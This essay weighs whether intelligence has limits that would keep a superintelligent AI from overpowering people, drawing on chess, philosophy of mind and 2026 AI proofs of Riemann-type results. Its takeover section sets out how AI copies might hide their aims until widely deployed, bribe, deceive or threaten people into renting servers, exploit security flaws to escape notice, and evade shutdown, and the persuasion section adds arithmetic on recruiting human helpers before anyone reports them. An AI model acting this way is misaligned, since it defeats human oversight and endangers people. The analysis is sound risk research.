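You can still predict some things about a smarter agent despite Campbell's objection. *Vingean uncertainty*, another forum entry, explains why you can expect the chess computer Deep Blue to beat you even though you can't always predict its moves. If you could always predict them, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.

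Suppose a novice has no idea which of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves is best and gives each a probability of 5%. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the novice's probabilities. On every turn, the novice has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

Deep Blue searches ahead and rejects nearly all disastrous moves, so when it plays a move that looks terrible, the move probably has an advantage that the novice missed. A terrible-looking move from RandomBlue probably is terrible. Suppose the novice cannot recognise disastrous moves, and so gives them a total probability of 10% in each position. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has only a 1.5% chance of avoiding them all.

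In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident enough of the destination to get into the car. For that, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

A chess player's goal and ability are easy to establish, since players want to win and their past results show how good they are. Even someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can use ratings to predict results. In the standard rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

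The argument is weaker for a superintelligence in the wider world, because people may not know its goals and it has no record of contests there. The argument also requires that intelligence affect the result, so it gives no reason to expect Garry Kasparov to beat a novice at guessing coin tosses. Some of an agent's behavior is also easier to predict than the rest. As Arbital points out, a novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock the board over.

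The chess example is a reply to people who won't believe a superintelligence could win unless they are told exactly how. It cannot show that winning is possible in a particular case.

### Stories do not come with probabilities

Yudkowsky begins his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* by recalling that when he mentioned advanced AI, the listener brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

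Yudkowsky objects that a story has to commit to one version of events. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to decide what colour the heroine's earrings are. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. A whole novel written like that would be unreadable, but without the percentages, readers cannot tell which details the author thought likely and which merely suited the plot.

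A film also presents people with one detailed possibility before they have any reason to single it out. Yudkowsky loosely estimates that "AIs will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*" is a 100-bit proposition, so it would take 98 bits of evidence just to narrow the possibilities down to four. Someone who starts by debating whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped gathering nearly all of that evidence.

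Yudkowsky thinks people treat films like *The Terminator* more as history than as prophecy, as if the war in the film had happened on another planet and might happen again here. He caught himself doing the same. Somebody argued that Vinge did not expect brain-computer links to raise intelligence much, because a character in *Marooned in Realtime* has the most advanced technology and doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

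Vinge's choice might still be weak evidence of what he expected, and he knew a lot about computers. But his reasons for expecting it would be better evidence, and he could give those in an essay.

A plan for AI to take over the world is neither more nor less likely because it resembles a film. People who dismiss a risk as "science fiction" are drawing a conclusion from what screenwriters chose to write, just like people who believe in the risk because they saw it in a film.

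### Coherent stories about impossible things

A story can show that several ideas are compatible. In *Golem XIV*, Lem describes, without contradiction, a very intelligent military computer that neither cares about war nor wants to talk to people. The story is evidence against the claim that such a machine is inconceivable.

A fictional world can be coherent and still differ from the real one. In a 2002 interview with Jeremy Smith, *The Absence of God*, Chiang explained that some of his stories suppose that a discarded scientific theory is true. One such theory is preformation, the idea that each sperm cell contains a tiny, fully formed fetus. Chiang pointed out that this is hard to disprove without a powerful microscope. His characters use sound scientific methods and readers can follow every step, but the biology is false.

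A story may not even show that what it describes is coherent. In Chiang's "Division by Zero", a mathematician proves that any two numbers are equal, so arithmetic contradicts itself. If arithmetic is in fact consistent, no such proof can exist, but the story is still readable because Chiang describes the proof without giving it. Likewise, when a novelist writes that a machine found a way around the speed of light, readers learn only that the sentence makes sense. To show that this is possible, the novelist would have to supply the method, which people should then examine.

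Some authors supply enough detail for readers to check their claims. Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple was specific enough for titotal to check with a calculation. Nobody can do the same for the tiny machines at the end of that story, because Yudkowsky names no molecules or reactions.

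## Whether some truths are beyond a mind's imagination

Lem's Golem claims to have ideas that no human could grasp. Philosophers disagree about whether such ideas can exist. If they do, an artificial mind might use ideas that people could never learn, or it might fail at something because it lacked other ideas. New facts can correct what Clarke called a failure of imagination, but they would not help a mind that could not form the concepts needed to understand them.

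### Cognitive closure

In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a truth if its ways of forming concepts could never lead there. Rats are closed to things that monkeys understand, and monkeys to things that people understand. McGinn sees no reason to think that people are closed to nothing. His main example is consciousness:

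- Some natural property of the brain explains why its activity produces experience.
- Introspection shows people their experiences, but not their brains.
- Observing a brain, even with instruments, reveals matter arranged in space, but no experience.
- Scientists form new concepts to explain what they observe, so studying brains leads only to more concepts about matter.
- People therefore have no route to the property that connects the two.

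The fourth step is the weakest. Physicists have formed concepts very unlike anything they can see, such as the quantum wavefunction, and nobody has a complete list of the ways people form concepts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with animals, because a monkey can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness. McGinn could reply that people may understand a question without being able to understand its answer.

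The linguist Noam Chomsky has a more general argument, based on how children learn language. A child hears a limited number of sentences, which fit countless grammars, and still learns the right one. Chomsky concludes that the mind has a built-in structure that excludes most of the alternatives. A structure that makes some things easy to learn will make others impossible to learn, just as the genes that give an embryo arms prevent it from growing wings. He therefore separates *problems*, which people can hope to solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. He compares people to rats, which can learn complicated mazes but could never be trained to solve one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction.

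This is a good argument that some ideas come more easily to people than others. It is less convincing about which ideas people can understand with the help of effort, writing and mathematics. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, for example, but a student can calculate that it has 16 corners.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people have no such closures. He calls them *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation:

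- A universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as required, if it has enough time and memory.
- Thinking is a physical process, so a universal computer could carry out any thought that a superintelligence has.
- A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation.
- So a superintelligence can differ from a person only in speed and memory, and people can use computers to get more of both.

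Deutsch distinguishes following rules from understanding. He adds that people create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, a process with no obvious limit. He thinks claiming that part of the world is forever inexplicable to us is like claiming that it is supernatural. But McGinn says the property he thinks we can't understand is natural, and prime numbers are not supernatural just because rats can't understand them.

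Deutsch answers the comparison with rats by arguing that universality comes in a jump. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits are enough to write any number. In his view, humans crossed a similar threshold that rats did not. It is easy to prove that ten digits are enough, but no one has proved the equivalent for human explanations, or even defined "explanation" precisely enough to try.

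Deutsch also argues that anything the laws of physics permit is achievable with the right knowledge. If nobody could ever bring about some change, however much they knew, that impossibility would itself be a regularity of nature, so a law of physics would forbid the change.

Even if this is correct, it doesn't settle whether anyone can get the knowledge. Suppose a safe has a random 100-digit combination, the only record of it has burned, and the lock gives no clues. Physics permits someone to open the safe, and the knowledge they need is only 100 digits long. Yet an agent that tried 10^50 combinations per second would need about 10^42 years to try them all.

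### What the universality of computers implies

The argument from computation is weakest where it moves from carrying out a thought to understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce sensible answers. Some critics replied that the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese, but the man himself still wouldn't. Likewise, a person who worked through a superintelligence's computation by hand might reach its conclusion and have no idea why it was true.

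A universal computer can run any program, but someone has to write or find the program first. Universality therefore doesn't settle whether human curiosity and guesswork would ever lead to a particular idea.

Differences in speed can also be large enough to matter as much as differences in kind. Suppose a language model does a trillion arithmetic operations for each token. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32,000 years to produce one token. The 14 million tokens that Claude wrote to find its 3-SAT algorithm would take that person about 440 billion years, roughly 30 times the age of the universe.

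### Quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom holds that minds can differ in quality as well as in speed and memory. He defines a *quality superintelligence* as a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter in quality. A chimpanzee would not become a physicist by thinking a thousand times faster, and neither would a large team of chimpanzees.

Bostrom also points out that some people of otherwise normal intelligence lack one particular ability. Someone with face blindness may be an excellent mathematician but fail to recognise a close friend. This suggests that recognising faces takes specialised brain circuits as well as general intelligence. There may be other useful circuits that no human has, and an artificial mind could have them.

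People with face blindness often recognise friends by voice, hair or walk. This is slower and less reliable but achieves the same result, as Deutsch would expect. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks a mind that is merely fast could eventually build a better kind of mind and gain its abilities indirectly. The two therefore disagree less about what people could achieve in unlimited time than about whether "only speed and memory" is a useful description of the difference between minds.

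### A five-page proof that people had missed

The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 give some evidence about why people had failed to find them. One of the most revealing is about Landau-Siegel zeros.

Every prime number above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run the two groups are equally common. Mathematicians can use larger numbers to divide the primes into two groups in similar ways. If a Landau-Siegel zero existed, then for one of these divisions nearly all the primes over a very long range would be in the same group. Number theorists had tried for decades to prove that this never happens. OpenAI did so in a short manuscript dated 1 October. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, explains the argument in detail:

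- Suppose there is such a zero, so that nearly all the primes in a long range belong to one group.
- Construct a large matrix whose determinant leads to a whole number other than zero.
- The entries of the matrix limit how large this number can be. On a suitable scale, its logarithm is at most about 13/16.
- Each prime in the large group divides the number many times. With nearly all primes in that group, the logarithm must be close to 1 or more, which is a contradiction.

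Banks notes that this kind of argument was already familiar in transcendence theory, the study of numbers such as π that solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the original proof took eight pages and Banks's account took 19. *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) used a 1981 result to shorten the proof to six pages, and Ben Green of Oxford then shortened it to five.

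The number theorist Abhishek Saha asked why mathematicians had for decades missed a five-page proof that OpenAI's model found. They could understand it, since several rewrote it within weeks. The better explanation is that few people knew both the problem and the method, and none of them had tried combining the two. 凤凰网 reports that the model itself solved fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems it attempted, with an average of about three hours of computing on each.

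Mathematicians are now doing more with the result than checking it. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed comparing the strength of the new proofs by the numerical limits they give. There are exactly nine numbers, the largest being 163, for which a certain extension of the whole numbers has unique factorisation into primes. Each method for excluding Landau-Siegel zeros should also give a limit on how large a tenth could be, without using the known proof that there is none. An older method gives a limit of e^55, or about 8×10^23. Tao suggested that AI could do the tedious calculations for each new proof.

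### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a much more famous conjecture about primes, and its proof is much longer. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version. The number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from the number expected if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln x chance of being prime. For n = 1 million, the expected number is about 78,628 and the actual number is 78,498, so the error is 130, while √n is 1,000.

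The error depends on the zeros of the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859. Each relevant zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave grows as n^σ, where σ is the zero's real part. Riemann conjectured that σ is always 1/2. In October OpenAI released a proof that σ is never more than 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had worked through the proof by 19 October. The proof contained no new concepts, but it connected old ones in unexpected ways.

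Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the full proof and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the computer checks that confirmed it. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

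*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument:

1. A certain sum over primes stays below a limit throughout some very long ranges, however far along the number line one looks.
2. A zero with σ greater than 1/2 would conflict with that limit, so there is none.
3. The zeros come in mirrored pairs, σ and 1 − σ, so there is none with σ less than 1/2 either.

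Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The difficulty is in the first, which uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that each turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A sum up to x takes about √x lifts, so a sum up to a million would take about a thousand.

By early December, people had explained only part of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with several AI models, reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but does not prove them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of the crucial bound. The number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to a packed hall in Cambridge on 1 December (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem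 is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

The length of the original proof is poor evidence that people can't understand it. The proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, so much of the original length was unnecessary. At one minute per line and 2,000 hours a year, the reading time fell from about 140 years to about eight months. Alpöge had not tried to keep the original short. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted the 250,000-page written version he had mentioned was a joke and that the real one had about 60,000 pages.

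The breadth of the proof may be a more serious obstacle. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and the sorting relied on file names, but they fit what mathematicians have said about AI proofs. Few people know 12 fields well enough to search for connections among them.

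Zador also recalls that in March 2026 Terence Tao expected that solving such a problem would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of AI's reach. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, a new connection was enough.

### An "alien" proof

The expert reaction that best fits the idea of closure came from Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she described the central construction of OpenAI's proof, a recursive code, as "some alien craziness".

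She sent those messages on the evening of the release, so they give her first impression. Many of her complaints were about the writing, such as irrelevant citations and claims scattered across the paper. She also suspected there might be a proof using a more natural code. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version and got one. Gasarch expects people to understand the new proofs eventually. To speed this up, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited mathematicians to help rewrite OpenAI's papers.

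### Failure to search or inability to understand

| AI proof | What people had explained | Likeliest reason people had not found it |
|---|---|---|
| No Landau-Siegel zeros | All of it, in as few as five pages | Nobody tried the right combination of known ideas |
| σ is at most 7/8 | The argument, within two weeks | Hidden connections between known ideas |
| Unique Games | Still unclear in mid-October, though a more readable version existed | Possibly an idea that seemed unnatural |
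| Riemann hypothesis | The outline and final steps, but not the main bound | The search was too broad and long for one person |

These cases mostly suggest that people had not searched widely enough. They are weak evidence against closure in McGinn's sense, because people chose all the problems and designed the language in which every statement and step is written. A truth that humans could not express would never have been among those problems.

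A different kind of test is whether people can learn concepts from a machine. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internal workings of the chess program AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games, and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. All four then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. But the researchers had kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the result doesn't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts.

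Some theorems may have no proof short enough for a person to take in. No computer can calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, it could solve the halting problem by searching every proof up to that limit for one that a given program stops. It follows that some fairly short theorems have only proofs too long to fit in the observable universe. A mind with more memory could handle longer proofs than people can, but some would be too long for any mind.

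People may also fall behind even if no truth is beyond their understanding. Aaronson expects mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof, and wonders how many more such results will arrive in the meantime. If AI keeps producing proofs faster than people can absorb them, there will always be many that nobody has understood yet.

### Whether an artificial mind would have closures

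Chomsky's argument about built-in structure should apply to machines too. Any learner with limited data has to favour some hypotheses over others, and Putnam proved that every predictor a computer can run fails to learn some patterns. The transformer that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law is a practical example. An artificial mind's blind spots may differ from ours, so people and AI systems might each notice things the other misses.

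Current AI systems may be further limited because they learn largely from human writing. Gasarch doubts that current language models can produce truly new ideas, although he thinks they may help to design something that can. The Landau-Siegel and Riemann proofs are consistent with his doubt, since both seem to have combined existing ideas in new ways. They don't confirm it, because an AI that can solve a problem with known ideas doesn't need to invent new ones.

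An AI could also overcome some limits on what it can conceive by changing its own design. It might train thousands of successors with different structures and keep those that solved problems it could not. It wouldn't need to know in advance which concept was missing. Evolution, which has no understanding of its own, produced minds that understand prime numbers from ancestors that did not. The AI would still need a way to recognise success, which is easy for a proof in Lean and much harder for a theory of consciousness.

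A missing concept does not always prevent an agent from getting a result. Farmers improved wheat and cattle for thousands of years without the concept of a gene, by breeding from the best plants and animals. Mathematicians can assume the Riemann hypothesis and derive results from it without knowing why it would be true. Working without the right concept is often slow, and it can fail where trials are expensive or mistakes are permanent. Genetics let breeders predict the results of some crosses without waiting for the offspring to grow.

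## Whether the limits are low enough to prevent catastrophe

A limit on intelligence protects people only if it keeps an AI below the level it would need to do serious harm. Nobody can forecast a thunderstorm three months ahead, for example, but an AI could disable a power grid without such a forecast. People who agree about the limits can therefore still disagree about the danger if they differ on how much ability a catastrophe would take.

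### How little superiority might be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI might not have to be smarter than people to defeat them. He assumes that the AI systems people keep building will work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether the systems would succeed. He leaves their motives for other essays.

Karnofsky's argument rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Once a company has trained a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, it can use the same hardware to run many copies. For a system built around 2036, he estimates that the hardware could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also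 earn money and rent more hardware.

The number of copies that could run depends heavily on how much computation a human-level mind needs. Davidson and colleagues expected GPT-6's training to take 10^29 operations. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations per second, the same amount of computation would run about three million copies for a year. Carlsmith's plausible range would give from about 30,000 to 300 million copies. Three million copies working day and night would put in as many hours as 14 million full-time employees. This is far fewer than Karnofsky's estimate, but still more than any company or army has.

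Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being much better than people in only one or two respects. They point out that human groups have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. But tens of thousands of local people who hated Aztec rule fought on his side, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. An attacker can therefore start with few resources and gain control of other people's. The case also suggests that an AI would need allies or luck as well as superior technology.

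Superior technology does not always win, either. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban and still failed to keep them from retaking Afghanistan in 2021. But it was trying to build a stable government, which is harder than destroying one. An AI would face some of the same difficulties if it wanted people alive and obedient, but not if it didn't care whether they survived.

### Whether people could switch it off

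Three million copies would need about 180,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors and a third of a gigawatt of power. The processors would all fit in one large data centre, and somebody could cut its electricity.

Karnofsky thinks this would make a takeover harder but probably not prevent it. The copies could behave well while companies spread them through the economy, just as people planning a revolution avoid attacks they would lose. Meanwhile, they could bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them. They might also exploit security flaws to make a company believe they were doing its work. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

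None of these steps requires new physics or molecular nanotechnology. But the copies would have to stay united and undetected until they could survive an attempt to shut them down. Copies of one system share the same training, so they might cooperate better than a human army. Their similarity would also help the defenders, who could offer a copy thousands of fake opportunities to rebel and learn how the others would probably behave.

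Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs coordinate against people. If they have different goals, some might defend humanity, but only if they are strong enough. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion would widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind. If AI made ten years of progress in six months, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

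### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that the most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning. He says that physicists do not run the world, and that Donald Trump is powerful because the US government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, gives him authority. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

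A reader replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Power may depend on charisma and ambition as well as intelligence, but that doesn't make intelligence unimportant. Comparisons among people also cover only a narrow range of ability. Height explains little about which professional basketball players win, because they are all tall, but a team of four-year-olds would have no chance against them. The reader added that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share what it learns.

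In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but argue that people can stop this capability from turning into power by limiting what each system can access, monitoring it and making its actions reversible. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and attribute humanity's power to its knowledge and tools. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate. The analysis excludes military AI, one of the most direct routes to catastrophe.

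They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. In their view, machines beat humans at chess mainly because of speed, which matters in few other areas. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the LessWrong forum, objects that comparing AI with people who use it credits those people with every improvement in AI. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess played by teams of a human and a computer, and argued for years that such teams beat the best computers playing alone. According to the reply, the human partner stopped adding anything around 2013.

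The reply also notes that people lacked more than speed when it came to predicting protein structures. Whether human-AI teams can resist a hostile AI also depends on whether their own AI is trustworthy. If it secretly worked for the hostile AI, the team would be better off without it.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI will be much better than people at tasks with short horizons and clear feedback, but that its advantage will shrink for plans that stretch over years, because the world is too unpredictable. If each week of a plan has a 95% chance of going as expected, a four-week plan has an 81% chance of running without a surprise, and a one-year plan has only a 7% chance. On this view, people could use short-term AI tools and make the long-term decisions themselves.

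This is a good argument that a takeover would fail if it depended on decades of exact foresight. It is weaker for an agent that revises its plan every week, or one that waits for a good opportunity and then needs only a few days, because neither would have to predict much further ahead than the people it was trying to defeat.

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models would not seek power, because their goals come from their users, whereas evolution gave living things a drive to keep themselves alive. If correct, this makes an attack by an AI less likely, but it doesn't show that an attack would fail. Heylighen adds that the real world has too many interacting variables for any computer to work out a complete measure of how good every outcome is. But an agent can pursue a goal without such a measure. A company can seek profit without evaluating every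 possible future, and a chess program examines only a tiny fraction of possible games.

### Chess with missing pieces

A hostile AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity. Chess offers a way to measure how far skill can compensate for this, because a strong program can start a game without some of its pieces.

In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's ten highest-rated players. It gave him small advantages, such as an extra pawn, a rook for a knight or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon easily beat Komodo when the program started without a knight.

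More recently, developers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. An ordinary program chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is far behind it rates nearly every move as losing. The special versions avoid exchanging pieces and choose positions where a human is likely to make a mistake.

| Program's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Result |
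|---|---|---|---|
| A pawn or a similar disadvantage | Nakamura, 2016 | 45 minutes, plus 15 seconds a move | Komodo won 2.5–1.5 |
| A knight | Smerdon, 2020 | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Smerdon won 5–1 |
| A knight | Grandmasters online | A few minutes | Leela often wins |
| A queen | Club players online | A few minutes | Leela often wins |

The results depend on time as well as material. With only a few minutes, even a grandmaster makes mistakes that the program can exploit. With more time, an extra piece is worth more because the human can check each move and trade pieces until the advantage is decisive.

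Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A player with only a king can never win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Nobody knows whether being confined to a data centre would be that kind of handicap for an AI, or one it could overcome, as the chess engine Leela can when it plays without a knight.

Chess may understate what an AI could do, because an AI in the real world could recruit people from the other side, hide its actions or compete in a different way, and a chess program can't. Chess may also overstate an AI's advantage. A chess program knows the rules exactly and has practised on millions of games, while an AI attempting a takeover would have incomplete information and no chance to rehearse. Its human opponents could also ask for help, change the rules or possibly turn it off.

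### How persuasive AI is

An AI without a body would probably need people to help it, so persuasion matters more than most other skills. Several large experiments in 2025 measured how well AI systems persuade.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 1,242 people an online quiz in which a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade participants to choose particular answers. The human persuaders were paid for success, and participants earned more for correct answers. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human.

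In the largest study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. A model they had optimised for persuasion shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Around 40% of the effect of the AI conversations remained a month later. Giving the model personal information about participants added less than one point. Training and instructing models to be persuasive made a bigger difference than using ten times as much training computation, which added only about 1.6 points. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

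Real political choices seem harder to shift. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI that argued for one of the candidates. The AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect measured for earlier political advertising, but it would change few votes.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in most tests, being persuaded cost participants little or nothing, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. The quiz is a partial exception because participants who believed the AI's false claims lost money, though only small sums. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade someone to commit a serious crime.

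But persuading people to harm themselves or their employers doesn't always take superhuman ability. In 2024 the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime, much of it from fraud. That year, an employee in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. An AI that only matched the best human fraudsters could do a great deal of damage if it ran in millions of copies.

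Human unpredictability may limit manipulation less than some people argue, even if brains are chaotic, because a persuader can adjust to each reply instead of predicting the whole conversation. An AI can also approach many people. If each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help, asking 500 gives it a 99% chance of finding at least one helper.

Some of the people an AI asks for help will report it. If 1% of people agree to help and 10% alert the authorities, the AI has a 1 in 11 chance of finding a helper before the first report. If only 0.1% report it, the chance is 10 in 11. The AI's success might therefore depend less on how persuasive it is than on whether it can make its requests look harmless and whether anybody takes the reports seriously.

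### How far above experts a system might get

If human experts are already close to the ceiling on the skills that matter, a superintelligence would have little advantage over them. Kaj Sotala considers this possibility in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). Other writers had argued that the world's unpredictability makes extra intelligence less and less useful. Sotala replies that even if prediction has a limit, people may be far below it.

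According to Sotala's review of research on expertise, people become good at a task by learning to recognise kinds of situations, so that they know what to expect and what usually works. Experts seldom compare every option. Sotala describes a firefighter whose crew was spraying a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire that size. Without knowing why, the firefighter ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement.

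People can learn to do this only if they get good feedback. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions where experts perform well or badly. Chess masters, weather forecasters and test pilots are among the good performers, because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts are among the bad ones.

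People's poor performance at a task might mean that nobody could do better, or that they don't get enough feedback to learn. An AI could make up for scarce feedback by learning from far more cases than a person sees in a career. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on records of bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that it could have cut missed court dates and other failures among released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people. Judges therefore did much worse than was possible, although the program was far from perfect.

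People can perform a task well and still be far from the best possible performance. Shanteau classed chess masters among the experts who perform well, and computers have since become much better at chess than they are.

Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence and might develop significant real-world abilities fairly quickly. The review supports this as a possibility but does not measure how large the improvement would be. Politics and war are especially hard to judge because major crises are rare and differ from one another, so even an AI with perfect memory would have few comparable cases to learn from.

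### Attack and defence

How much superiority an attacker needs also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. A military rule of thumb is that an invading army should be three times as large as the defending one. Many people believe the attacker has the advantage in computer security, but Andrew Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that experts have never agreed on this.

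Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose when to strike and need to succeed only once. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and often have several layers of protection. Lohn considered how AI might affect each argument and found no single answer to whether it would favour attack or defence. For instance, an AI that finds security flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them.

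Some limits would slow defenders more than attackers. Vaccine developers must wait for trials to show that a vaccine is safe and effective before governments give it to billions of people, while somebody who releases a disease does not have to test it for safety. Slow experiments would delay an AI's own research, but they could also delay the response to an attack.

### What experts expect

Recent forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts differ by more than a decade. The forecasters in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, were Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly without much more hardware or new data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident.

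Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He had spent much of the previous 18 months arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities, and he still thinks they are worse than people at most jobs. But he argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so AI could become good at it first and then fix its own weaknesses.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, gave his forecast in a September interview with Patel. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in another interview with Patel in November.

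| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Christiano | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Schulman | Three to four years until AI surpasses top experts at all mental work done on a computer |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation of work most likely around 2040 |

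Schulman's figure comes from 张's report on the interview, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Another guest, Beren Millidge, suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still struggle in the real world. If so, benchmark scores would be a poor guide to the danger.

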